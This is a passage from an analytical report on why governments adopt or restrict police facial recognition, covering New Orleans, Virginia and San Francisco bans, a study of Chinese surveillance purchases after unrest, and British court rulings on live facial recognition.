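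Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after The Washington Post requested records about them. But the network kept sending matches to state and federal police, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), and Lagarde still sent the city's police what he called unsolicited tips. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, ACLU, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November 2025. Matthew Wollenweber, a researcher, had obtained the emails and complained to the police. The department dismissed his complaints, saying these requests were not a "use" of facial recognition.

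### The council's response since May 2025

Green and Thomas proposed an ordinance to let the police work with private providers of live facial recognition. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) identifies it as Ordinance 35,137. The council postponed the vote several times, and Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. A campaign spokesperson said it needed more study, partly because of a new state law on immigration enforcement. Kirkpatrick wanted the city to build its own live system instead. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said that idea also stalled, because people feared that state or federal agencies would take control of the system.

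By April 2026 the council had neither passed a law endorsing Project NOLA nor clearly prohibited police from cooperating with the network. Whittington said the city had "defaulted to a private model." Opponents stopped a vote to expand police powers, but that did not shut down the network, which had started without a vote.

Moreno, who co-wrote the original ban, became mayor in January 2026. On August 31 the city announced that, although it was short of money, it would not apply to the Model Cities Initiative, a $300 million federal program that offers cities money for police technology if they help with deportations and meet other conditions. *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) describes weeks of local opposition to the grant. The decision is evidence against a simple cost explanation, though the program covered much more than facial recognition and the city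 may have declined because of the immigration terms. In August the council also unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026).

### Virginia replaces its ban with rules

Virginia's ban on local police use of facial recognition took effect in July 2021 and lasted 12 months. The law that replaced it lets police search for a person they reasonably suspect was involved in a crime. It also lets them identify witnesses, victims and dead bodies, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States*. The software must score at least 98 percent in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Live surveillance remains illegal, a match cannot justify a warrant, and misuse can be a misdemeanor.

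Vendor lobbying is the best-supported explanation for the loosening of these bans. Scott Surovell, a Virginia state senator, told Reuters that developers had little input when the state's ban passed in 2021 and that their lobbyists came prepared the following year. Lashrecse Aird, the ban's sponsor, thought the companies wanted a model law that they could use to defeat bans elsewhere. New Orleans voted for similar rules three weeks after Virginia's took effect. Both sets of rules require supervisors to review searches, forbid arrests based on a match alone and ban live surveillance. The similarity fits Aird's account, but such rules were also circulating among police and legislators elsewhere, so it does not prove that New Orleans copied Virginia.

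Aird had left the legislature by 2022, and Republicans had won the state's House of Delegates and the governorship in November 2021. Those wins probably made repeal easier, but Surovell, a Democrat, sponsored the replacement in a senate that Democrats still controlled.

Better accuracy helped the lobbyists argue their case, but it does not explain the timing. NIST's 2018 tests showed that software could meet a 98 percent standard well before Virginia passed its ban. Federal tests in spring 2022 gave conflicting results on bias. The Department of Homeland Security found little variation across skin tones, while the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, found that major tools disproportionately failed to match African Americans.

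### California's limit expires

California's three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras ended on January 1, 2023, because state senators had added an end date to the 2019 bill. The ACLU tried to make the ban permanent, but law enforcement resisted. Jennifer Jones, an ACLU lawyer in Northern California, blamed news coverage of retail theft and smash-and-grab robberies.

Crime and police lobbying may therefore have blocked a renewal, but the end date was set in 2019, before murders rose. There is little sign that price or accuracy mattered. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had announced in 2019 that it would not add face matching to them, so most departments had no product they could switch on as soon as the ban expired.

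### San Francisco loosens the law around its ban

San Francisco has kept its ban but loosened the 2019 surveillance law that contains it. In September 2022 the Board of Supervisors approved a 15-month trial in which police could watch live footage from private security cameras, for up to 24 hours at a time, during investigations and large events. Coda Story cites a poll in which about 65 percent of the city's voters felt less safe than in 2019, although murders had fallen that year.

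In March 2024 about 54 percent of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets police use drones and install public cameras more freely, and use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before they need a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors. Opponents warned that this would weaken oversight of every new tool. Proposition E reversed part of the law that contained the ban on facial recognition, but the ban itself remained in the city's code, and in 2025 The Washington Post still counted San Francisco among the cities with one.

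Breed was already mayor when the ban passed in 2019. The difference was that she now faced an election in November 2024 and voters were worried about crime. Lower prices or better accuracy might have been reasons to repeal the ban, but the measure did not repeal it. San Francisco's police may have felt less need for a repeal because some officers had quietly asked neighboring departments to run searches for them, as The Washington Post found.

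### Murders rose in cities that kept their bans

Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, kept their bans even though murders rose, so rising murder alone is not enough to end a ban. Minneapolis had about 48 murders in 2019 and more than 90 in 2021. Portland went from about 35 to about 90 over the same period and had even more in 2022. In both cities, the total for 2020 and 2021 was more than double the total for the two years before, a steeper rise than in New Orleans.

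New Orleans still had a much higher murder rate, with close to 60 murders per 100,000 residents in 2021, compared with a little over 20 in Minneapolis and about 14 in Portland. A council might respond to the level of murder rather than the rise, and a single repeal can't show which matters. The ban in New Orleans also restricted the police more, because they had regularly asked the state for face searches and could no longer do so. Repeal would have offered little in a city whose police had never relied on these searches.

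Worry about crime also affected places without an unusual number of murders. Officials in West Lafayette, Indiana, a small university town, rejected a proposed ban twice, in late 2021 and early 2022. David Sanders, the councilman who proposed the bans, said concern about low police morale dominated the response.

New Orleans did not restore its ban when crime fell. By May 2025 violent crime was at a historic low, according to Asher, but the police and some councilors were asking for more freedom to use facial recognition. They cited the New Year's Day attack that killed 14 people on Bourbon Street and, later, the escape of ten inmates from the city's jail. Crime seems to have helped create an opportunity for repeal, but officials and lobbyists still had to act on it.

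### How many bans have ended

Twenty-two local governments, from San Francisco in May 2019 to Anchorage in April 2023, passed facial recognition bans that covered their own agencies. New Orleans repealed its ban, and the other 21 appear to still be in force. The table also lists three state laws and Baltimore's moratorium, which exempted the police.

| Law | When it applied | How it ended or changed | Time until then |
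|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans ban | December 2020 to July 2022 | Council repealed the ban on requesting searches | 19 months |
| Virginia ban on local police use | July 2021 to July 2022 | Legislature replaced it with rules for use | 12 months |
| California limit on body cameras | January 2020 to January 2023 | Expired | 36 months |
| Baltimore moratorium | 2021 to December 2022 | Expired | About 16 months |
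| Vermont ban on police use | From October 2020 | Legislature allowed searches in child sex crime cases in 2021 | Under 15 months |

The number of reversals depends on what a forecaster wants to predict. Only New Orleans and Virginia voted to replace a ban on police use with rules that generally allow it under conditions. Counting the two bans that expired brings the total to four, and Vermont makes it five if one exception counts as substantial loosening. New Orleans is the only reversal among the 22 local bans.

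The 22 local bans add up to about 136 years, counting each from the date of its vote to December 2026, or to July 2022 for New Orleans. The newest, Anchorage's, has lasted 44 months, so every surviving local ban is older than any of the five laws in the table was when it ended or changed. All five changes came between 2021 and January 2023. A forecaster who assumes that bans end at a steady rate would miss both patterns.

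## Chinese prefectures: buying facial recognition after unrest

Chinese police do not face council votes like those that banned or restored facial recognition in American cities, so their purchases show more clearly what makes a government want the technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues tested whether local security agencies buy more of it after protests and other unrest. They compared 344 prefectures, which rank between provinces and counties and typically contain a city and the countryside around it.

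### Contracts and unrest by quarter

The economists found the purchases, 28,023 public security contracts from 2013 to 2019, in the finance ministry's database. Besides the police, "public security" here includes border control, the Communist Party commissions that handle domestic stability, and some "smart city" offices.

The unrest data come from GDELT, which uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. They cover 9,267 events in China from 2014 to 2020. In an average three-month period, only about a quarter of the unrest consisted of protests. The rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or a change of leaders, and threats of action, such as a boycott.

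The main regression relates purchases in one quarter to unrest in the quarter before:

purchases(i, t+1) = β × unrest(i, t) + α(t) + γ(i) + δ(t) × X(i) + ε(i, t)

Here i is the prefecture and t is the quarter. γ(i) is a constant for each prefecture, which removes lasting differences such as a habit of heavy policing. α(t) is a constant for each quarter, which removes changes that affected the whole country at once. X(i) stands for local characteristics such as income, and their influence, δ(t), can vary by quarter. ε(i, t) is whatever the model leaves unexplained. β, the number of interest, measures whether a prefecture buys more than usual after a quarter with more unrest than usual. The delay of one quarter allows for the time it takes to issue a contract.

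An increase in unrest of one standard deviation, or 18.5 events, is followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.20 standard deviations. A standard deviation of purchases is 3.5 contracts, so that is about 0.7 extra contracts. An increase of 18.5 events is very large, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 events a quarter.

Purchases were only slightly higher than usual just before unrest, rose sharply in the quarter after it, and then fell back. If fast economic growth or a planned crackdown had caused both the unrest and the buying, purchases would probably have started to rise earlier.

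### Why the economists used the weather

Timing alone can't rule out a hidden cause. A city government that plans to demolish a neighborhood might order cameras for the site in the same months that residents protest, and the order would wrongly appear in the regression as an effect of the protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to isolate unrest that was unrelated to local officials' plans. A thunderstorm can keep people at home, and extreme weather can cause hardship that brings them out to protest, but neither depends on what the police intend to buy.

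The economists first predicted unrest from the weather, then measured how purchases responded to only the part of unrest that the weather predicted. They started with 18 weather variables and used a statistical procedure called LASSO to select the useful ones. Weather matters little on a day when nobody in China is protesting, so they also included combinations of each variable with whether unrest had occurred in another prefecture that day. The top variable selected was thunder on days with unrest elsewhere.

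| Control added to the regression | Plain estimate | Estimate with unrest predicted from weather |
|---|---|---|
| Local income (GDP) | 0.199 | 0.377 |
| Population | 0.196 | 0.377 |
| Local government revenue | 0.199 | 0.377 |
| Earlier facial recognition purchases | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| All four | 0.205 | 0.348 |

The weather estimates of 0.35 to 0.38 are probably too high. The procedure splits the data at random, and the result depends on the split. When the economists repeated it with 100 different splits, the median estimate was 0.241, not far above the plain estimate. They suggest that the weather estimates may be larger because errors in counting unrest lower the plain estimate, or because weather affects unrest most in prefectures that own little facial recognition and are most ready to buy it.

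The method also assumes that weather affects purchases only through unrest. A flood could break that assumption by prompting a city to buy cameras for emergency work. Beraja and colleagues found that weather alone, without the information about unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases.

### Income and government revenue

The controls for income and revenue test whether money explains the pattern. An economic boom might bring a prefecture migrants and labor disputes as well as more money for software. Richer prefectures might also have bought sooner as prices fell, in the same years that their unrest happened to rise. The regression allows for both possibilities by letting the link between local income and purchases change every quarter. The plain estimate stays between 0.196 and 0.205 whichever control is added.

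The controls for income and revenue also matter for the weather estimates, because bad weather can damage harvests and tax receipts and so change what a government can afford. The estimate is 0.377 with either control, so the link between unrest and purchases is not a side effect of local wealth. Wealth may still affect purchases, but the results table does not report the effect of either control.

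### Contracts counted by firm and unrest counted from the news

The economists matched contracts by supplier, so an order for ordinary cameras could count as facial recognition if it went to a listed hardware maker such as Hikvision. After unrest, camera purchases rose by about 0.43 standard deviations, even more than facial recognition purchases, so some of the apparent demand for facial recognition could be demand for cameras. The safest reading is that unrest leads local agencies to buy more surveillance equipment from firms that also make facial recognition.

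The analysis counts contracts regardless of size, so a system covering 30 million people counts the same as a small upgrade. The count also doesn't show when a prefecture first adopted the technology, so the results describe how much governments buy rather than how adoption spread.

News reports miss much of the unrest in China, where the state controls the media. Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that GDELT's totals are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. If reporters always miss about the same share of events in a given prefecture, the prefecture constants correct for much of the error. Random gaps in coverage would make the plain estimate too small.

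A change in openness would be a bigger problem. If officials in one prefecture became more willing to let reporters work and more diligent about posting contracts, recorded unrest and recorded purchases would rise together even if actual unrest and purchases stayed the same. The weather estimates are the best answer to this objection, because thunderstorms don't affect how open officials are.

### Whether the purchases worked

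*AI-tocracy* also gives evidence that security agencies had some reason to buy the technology. In weather that usually goes with unrest, prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition had less unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases weakened the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. Purchases by public bodies outside security, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run local governments.

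The evidence that the software reduced later unrest is weaker than the evidence that unrest led prefectures to buy it. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and the prefectures that bought more software may have tightened control in other ways that the economists could not measure. The economists did account for police hiring, and the result hardly changed.

Police hiring fell in the year after a department bought the software, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Chinese agencies, unlike most American departments, may therefore save on patrol officers as well as gain control over protests, which would give them a financial reason to buy.

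### Who buys from China abroad

Beraja, Kao and their same two colleagues then studied international trade in surveillance AI. The 2025 version of their paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, covers 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021. They began with the sources behind Feldstein's index of AI surveillance, then searched company websites and news reports, and a research assistant checked each deal. Chinese firms made 250 of the deals and American firms 215.

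The economists divided the 100 largest economies by Polity score, a standard rating of how democratic a country is. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

| Importing countries | From all suppliers | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 autocracies and weak democracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies, which are generally richer, made about twice as many deals in total. The economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI after adjusting for income and distance and comparing these imports with those of other advanced technology, such as robots and drones. The adjusted difference is only about 3 percentage points.

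The choice of supplier differs much more. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its other advanced exports. American exports showed no such tilt. Three of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) restricted their sales in 2018 or later, but the pattern was similar before 2018.

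Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy facial recognition from China in years of unrest. A one standard deviation increase in unrest was associated with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a deal that year. Imports did not rise in the two years before or after. Beraja and colleagues found no similar rise among mature democracies, in purchases from American firms, or in imports of other advanced technology.

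This is weaker evidence than the Chinese contracts provide. The simplest version of the estimate is not significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the versions that allow for each country's own trend are only just significant. The data are yearly, so they don't show whether a deal came before or after unrest in the same year. The definition of unrest is also broader than in the Chinese study, covering 12 types of event, including investigations and expressions of disapproval.

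Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. The economists treat both as parts of the same move toward political control and do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Purchases from American firms during unrest were associated with a similar but less certain decline.

The economists name price as one possible reason that autocracies choose Chinese products, along with features suited to controlling protests and possible subsidies from Beijing. They could observe contract values for only about 5 percent of deals. Among those, the median was $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for the others, but the data don't show how many cameras or searches each contract bought, so either group could have the lower price per camera.

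### Chinese law and the police

China has adopted several laws on facial recognition since 2020, and they restrict companies much more than the police. Lawyers Jyh-An Lee and Peng Zhou (2025) call this an asymmetric model. *FRT Regulation in China* traces it through the civil code, a 2021 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court, and the Personal Information Protection Law of the same year. Companies generally need a person's consent to process facial data. Article 26 of the 2021 law lets operators install identification equipment in public places if public security requires it. They must put up signs and may not use the data for anything else without consent, according to the translation in Prighter's *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. The law also punishes violations by state agencies more lightly, through internal correction and discipline.

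Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a safari park in Hangzhou that had begun requiring annual pass holders to scan their faces. In April 2021 an appeal court held the park liable for using Guo's facial data without consent, and state television later listed the case among the year's ten most important. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected in 2019 to a plan to sort Beijing subway passengers by face recognition, arguing that the transit agency had no authority to do so without a public hearing. The social media site Weibo suspended Lao's account. The agency delayed the plan for nearly two years, then introduced the system in several stations in 2022 as a voluntary express lane.

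The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) came into force on June 1, 2025. They require organizations to offer another way to verify identity if a person refuses a face scan, and to register with the authorities once they store the faces of 100,000 people. Facial recognition equipment in public places must be necessary for public security. The final text is looser than the 2023 draft, partly to avoid restricting the technology too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025).

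The Measures' duties to notify people and to keep facial data on the device that collected it apply only where no other law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The Measures do not exempt the police by name, but police could use this exception, since matching faces against a central list means sending data off the device. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the Measures jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, and police help enforce them. Biometric Update's *China toughens rules on private FRT while consolidating Beijing’s digital rule* notes that the government was restricting private use of facial recognition while preparing its own national digital ID.

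The other rules, the *Regulations on the Management of the Public Security Video Imaging Information System* (2025), cover video surveillance in general. China's State Council published them in February 2025, and they took effect on April 1. Under the regulations, local governments plan the cameras on main roads and squares and pay for them from their own budgets. Police supervise the systems and their own staff's use of them. Other state agencies may retrieve footage to carry out their legal duties. The largest fine for breaking the regulations is 20,000 yuan, about $2,760.

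Neither set of rules requires the police to get purchases approved by a court, a local legislature or an independent regulator. Of the obstacles that stopped purchases in American cities, the main one that remains under the Chinese rules is the local budget.

### Political demand and the overall level

Unrest clearly affects where and when Chinese agencies buy, but it probably accounts for a small part of their total purchases. By the plain estimate, the 2.4 events in an average quarter would lead to about 0.09 extra contracts, about 5 percent of the average of 1.7. The highest weather estimate would give about 10 percent. These figures are rough, partly because the article's averages do not match its totals. An average of 2.4 events a quarter implies nearly 20,000 events in all, about twice the 9,267 reported.

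The calculation also leaves out political demand that does not depend on recent events. If officials in a restless region buy steadily because they always expect trouble, the prefecture constant absorbs that buying. If Beijing starts a national surveillance program for political reasons, the quarter constant absorbs it.

The quarter constant also absorbs falling prices, so *AI-tocracy* cannot show whether price sets the overall level of buying. Some indirect evidence suggests it might. Contracts with facial recognition firms rose steadily from 2013, both for security agencies and for public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools. Hospitals have little reason to fear protests, so something besides unrest was raising demand. Cheaper and better software could explain this, but so could Beijing's campaign to lead the world in AI.

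Purchases prompted by unrest may have lowered the cost of facial recognition. In the two years after a firm won its first security contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, it released about ten more software products, an increase of nearly 50 percent, and many were for commercial customers. In the threshold model, unrest raises the benefit of adoption for one prefecture. If the resulting contracts also help firms make better or cheaper products, they make adoption more likely in places that had no unrest.

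## London and South Wales: live facial recognition under court challenge

British police, like Chinese police, can start using facial recognition without a vote by any city council. But British courts can rule their use of it unlawful, and one did in 2020, when Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, won a case against South Wales Police. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost a similar case against London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) in April 2026. By then the Met was scanning more than three million faces a year.

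### The first trials

The Met first tested live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, according to South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. South Wales Police led the national trials, with funding from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The force used the technology about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, including at large public events, and may have scanned 500,000 faces.

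The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) describes two of these deployments. On December 21, 2017, police scanned shoppers from a van on Queen Street in Cardiff from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. They were looking for 382 people wanted on warrants, 536 suspects and one person suspected of a serious crime. The software found ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and police made two arrests. At a defence industry exhibition the following March, the software correctly identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the previous year's event, but police made no arrests.

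The Met ended its own trial phase in January 2020 and made live facial recognition a regular part of its work.

### What Bridges won

Bridges was not on a watchlist, but said the cameras had scanned him on both days. He asked for a judicial review, in which judges decide whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy is wise. A lower court rejected his whole claim in September 2019. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal unanimously allowed three of his five grounds of appeal (press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable*, 2020).

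| Issue | Result for Bridges | The court's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clear law governed the interference with privacy | Won | Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras |
| Whether the interference was proportionate | Lost | The possible benefits were great and the effect on Bridges was minor |
| Data protection assessment | Won | Police wrote it on the mistaken basis that they were not infringing privacy rights |
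| Data protection policy document | Lost | The court did not need to decide, because both deployments came before the 2018 data protection law took effect |
| Equality duty | Won | Police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex |

The court found no clear evidence that the software was in fact biased. The police broke the equality duty by failing to check.

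The most important issue was whether the police had used facial recognition "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires when the state interferes with private life. The judges took this to mean there must be published rules clear enough that the outcome does not depend on the will of whoever applies them. One South Wales document allowed watchlists to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police. No document limited where the cameras could go.

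The judges also held that a police force's own published policies can count as "law" for this purpose, so a force could fix the main defect itself without waiting for Parliament. They declined to draft the rules but suggested that a policy might, for example, require reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist will be at the location.

If Bridges had won on proportionality, better paperwork could not have made those two deployments lawful. But the judges considered the effect negligible for people whose faces are scanned and whose data is then deleted. They added that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many people experience it. That reasoning helps a force that wants to scan millions of people. However, the judges noted that Bridges had challenged two specific deployments, and suggested that a challenge to a general policy might call for a wider assessment.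 Deka Chambers' *Judgment in Bridges* (2020) called the result a narrow victory.

South Wales Police did not appeal. It rewrote its policies and later resumed live facial recognition.

### Thompson, Carlo and the Met's new rules

On February 23, 2024, the Met's cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on a watchlist because he was on bail over a suspected assault on Thompson. Officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints.

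Three weeks later, the Met decided to review its policy. In May, Thompson and Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court. The Met accepted that parts of its rules were unclear and could seem more permissive than it intended, and it published new rules on September 11, 2024. That December it agreed to pay Thompson a settlement, and she and Carlo dropped their case against the old rules and challenged the new ones instead. No court decided whether the rules in force when the Met stopped Thompson met the Bridges standard.

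Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, describe the new policy. It allows live facial recognition in three situations:

- at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be
- to protect large events and critical infrastructure, such as Heathrow Airport
- where specific intelligence suggests that someone eligible for a watchlist will be present

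Each situation has its own rules on who may go on the watchlist, and an authorising officer must find every deployment proportionate.

The Met identifies hotspots by dividing London into a fixed grid of hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which its crime is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. Between a quarter and a half of each command area could therefore qualify, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Even low-crime parts of London have hotspots, because each hexagon is compared only with others in its command area.

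Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy let police use live facial recognition almost anywhere busy, and they commissioned a mathematical analysis from Martin Utley, a professor at University College London, to show it. The judges refused to admit the analysis because the legal question was whether rules constrained officers' choices, not how much of London the rules covered. They dismissed the claim on April 21, 2026, holding that officers could still use judgment, but within clear limits and under senior supervision. The judges interpreted the policy's reference to "operational experience" in choosing hotspots as the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's hunch.

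According to the High Court's judgment in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that it broke the equality duty, so someone else could still make either argument. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also noted that the narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

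### How many faces and how many arrests

The Met's published totals are much fuller than those for the early trials, but the Met is also arguing for the technology. The annual figures below come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* and South West Londoner. The count of 12 false alerts comes from the Met commissioner's statement in the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives the Westminster figures, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives those for Croydon, in south London. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports on the British Transport Police, who patrol the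 railways. A dash marks a missing figure, and the first two Met rows overlap.

| Force and period | Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 10,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Wales, May 2017 to April 2019 | About 50 | About 500,000 | – | – | – |
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | – | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 3 |
| Met, 2025 | – | Over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | About 3 |
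| Met, Westminster only, 2025 | 34 | Over 1 million | – | 147 | Under 1.5 |
| Met, Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | – | Over 470,000 | – | 173 | Under 3.7 |
| British Transport Police trial | – | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Met gives its false alert rate as 0.0003 percent of faces scanned. It is so low partly because almost nobody who walks past is on a watchlist. The share of alerts that are false is more informative. There were ten false alerts and 962 arrests, so if every arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1 percent of alerts were false. On Queen Street in 2017, two alerts in ten were false.

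Eight of the ten people in those false alerts were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. By a simple test, though, eight or more out of ten would be surprising unless about half the people scanned were Black, and roughly one in seven Londoners is Black. The Black share of people near the cameras may have been higher, and the Met may have used another comparison, such as the makeup of its watchlists.

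It is also hard to tell from the arrest totals how serious the cases were. Courts wanted 549 of the 962 people arrested, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*, and more than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. Big Brother Watch (2025) disputed that police were using the cameras to find serious wanted criminals. Some people on the watchlists are not wanted at all. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their restrictions.

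The Met reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent from the year before. Without a comparison with similar areas that had no cameras, the drop could reflect a wider fall in crime.

The railway trial cost £320,000 and did not directly lead to any arrests. Station crowds may contain fewer people on the watchlist, but the result is still a reason not to assume that the Met's rate would hold elsewhere.

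### Why borough councils could not refuse

Some London borough councils objected to live facial recognition on their streets, but they had no power to stop it. Unlike most American city councils, London's 32 borough councils don't fund their police and can't pass laws that bind them. The Met answers to the mayor of London and the home secretary, and its commissioner decides how officers work.

The Met's policy gives the boroughs no part in the procedure. A group chaired by a senior officer, at deputy assistant commissioner rank, decides which hotspots get the equipment, and an authorising officer approves the deployment. The policy does not list a council's consent as a condition. The judges in the Thompson and Carlo case were reviewing only whether the Met had stayed within the law, so they had no reason to consider what a borough wanted.

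So a borough motion against the cameras is a statement of opinion, and a forecaster would be wrong to count it as a ban. Boroughs may have slightly more influence over fixed cameras than over vans, because they own most of the lamp posts on their streets. Councils elsewhere in England and Wales generally have no more control over police operations than the boroughs do.

### More vans, fixed cameras and a promised law

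The national government has encouraged the technology from the start. It helped pay for the South Wales trials and has since put £11 million into tripling the number of camera vans available to forces in England and Wales, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A force that receives a van does not have to pay the full price itself. Adoption still varies, and in its police reform plan the government complained of patchy take-up of new technology and proposed that a new National Police Service buy it centrally, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

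Fixed cameras also reduce the equipment and staff that a deployment needs. According to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*, the Met put cameras on lamp posts at both ends of a Croydon shopping street and watched the feeds remotely, in its first deployments without a van. In June 2026 the Met announced similar cameras for the West End and Soho. The commissioner, Mark Rowley, argued that policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that permanent cameras were due to start scanning Oxford Street shoppers in December.

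Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) said the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. No statute deals specifically with police facial recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, human rights and data protection law, and their own policies.

The Home Office consulted the public on a legal framework from December 4, 2025, to February 12, 2026, and published its plans on November 4 in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). A new law would require police use to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area, much as the Court of Appeal had hinted in 2020. Forces would have to use software that has passed independent tests for bias. A single watchdog would replace several overseers and could seek an injunction to stop a force that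 broke the rules. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules would cover England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses.

The government had not introduced the bill by mid-November 2026. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, supported the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) also reports that forces were using live facial recognition in different ways. On November 25, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology.

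### Whether the ruling delayed adoption or helped it

One reading of the Bridges judgment is that it delayed adoption without changing the final level of use. South Wales Police already wanted the technology, had national funding for it, and resumed using it after rewriting its rules.

The other reading is that the judgment made wider use possible, because it showed every force which gaps to fill and let forces fill them with their own policies. UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* concluded that use would be proportionate if police wrote a narrow enough local policy. Zalnieriute, a legal scholar, instead emphasised that the ruling limited police discretion over whom to target and where. Both can be right, since the limits on officers are also why the Met's policy survived its court challenge. The judges who upheld it in 2026 checked it against the "who" and "where" questions from Bridges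 and found that it did not have the earlier defects.

The timing alone does not show how much the court challenges affected police use of facial recognition. About two thirds of the arrests the Met had counted by October 2025 came in the year after its September 2024 policy took effect, which suggests that clear rules helped. But the policy came four years after Bridges, and by then the police also had better software. The pandemic emptied streets and covered faces in 2020 and 2021, so a pause in those years cannot be attributed to the judges alone. In October 2025, the Met announced plans to expand while Thompson and Carlo's case was still undecided, so it was not waiting for a court's approval.

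The best evidence on whether the judgment delayed or helped adoption would be monthly deployment counts for every force since 2016 and the date each force published compliant rules. If the judgment only caused a delay, use should have returned to roughly its earlier path once the rules were in place. If it helped, use should have grown faster than before, and forces that had never run a trial should have started deployments soon after publishing rules modelled on the judgment. Internal minutes and legal advice could show whether lawyers had been holding back chiefs who wanted the cameras.

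The government's vans offer another test of whether legal certainty affected when forces started using live facial recognition. If it did, forces that already had compliant rules should have started sooner than others that could get a van at the same time. If they all started when the vans arrived, money and equipment were probably the main obstacle.

The present evidence supports the second reading more strongly for London than for South Wales, where police had been running trials for three years before the ruling. The judges in both places required rules that a willing police force could write, but they did not ban live facial recognition itself.

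## Como, Buenos Aires and São Paulo: city systems before regulators and courts

British judges asked the police for clearer rules, which the police could write themselves, but in Como, a city in northern Italy, the national data protection authority held that only a specific law could permit police to scan faces. Judges in Buenos Aires told the city to set up the oversight that its own laws already required. In São Paulo, auditors and then a judge halted the purchase of a camera network, each only briefly.

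| System | What stopped | Who stopped it | Legal ground | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Como, park cameras | Live facial recognition | Data protection authority, February 2020 | No law specifically allowed it | No legal route until September 2026 |
| Rome, Olympic Stadium | Face searches of spectators | Interior Ministry, at the same authority's request, May 2025 | No adequate legal basis | Still off in September 2026 |
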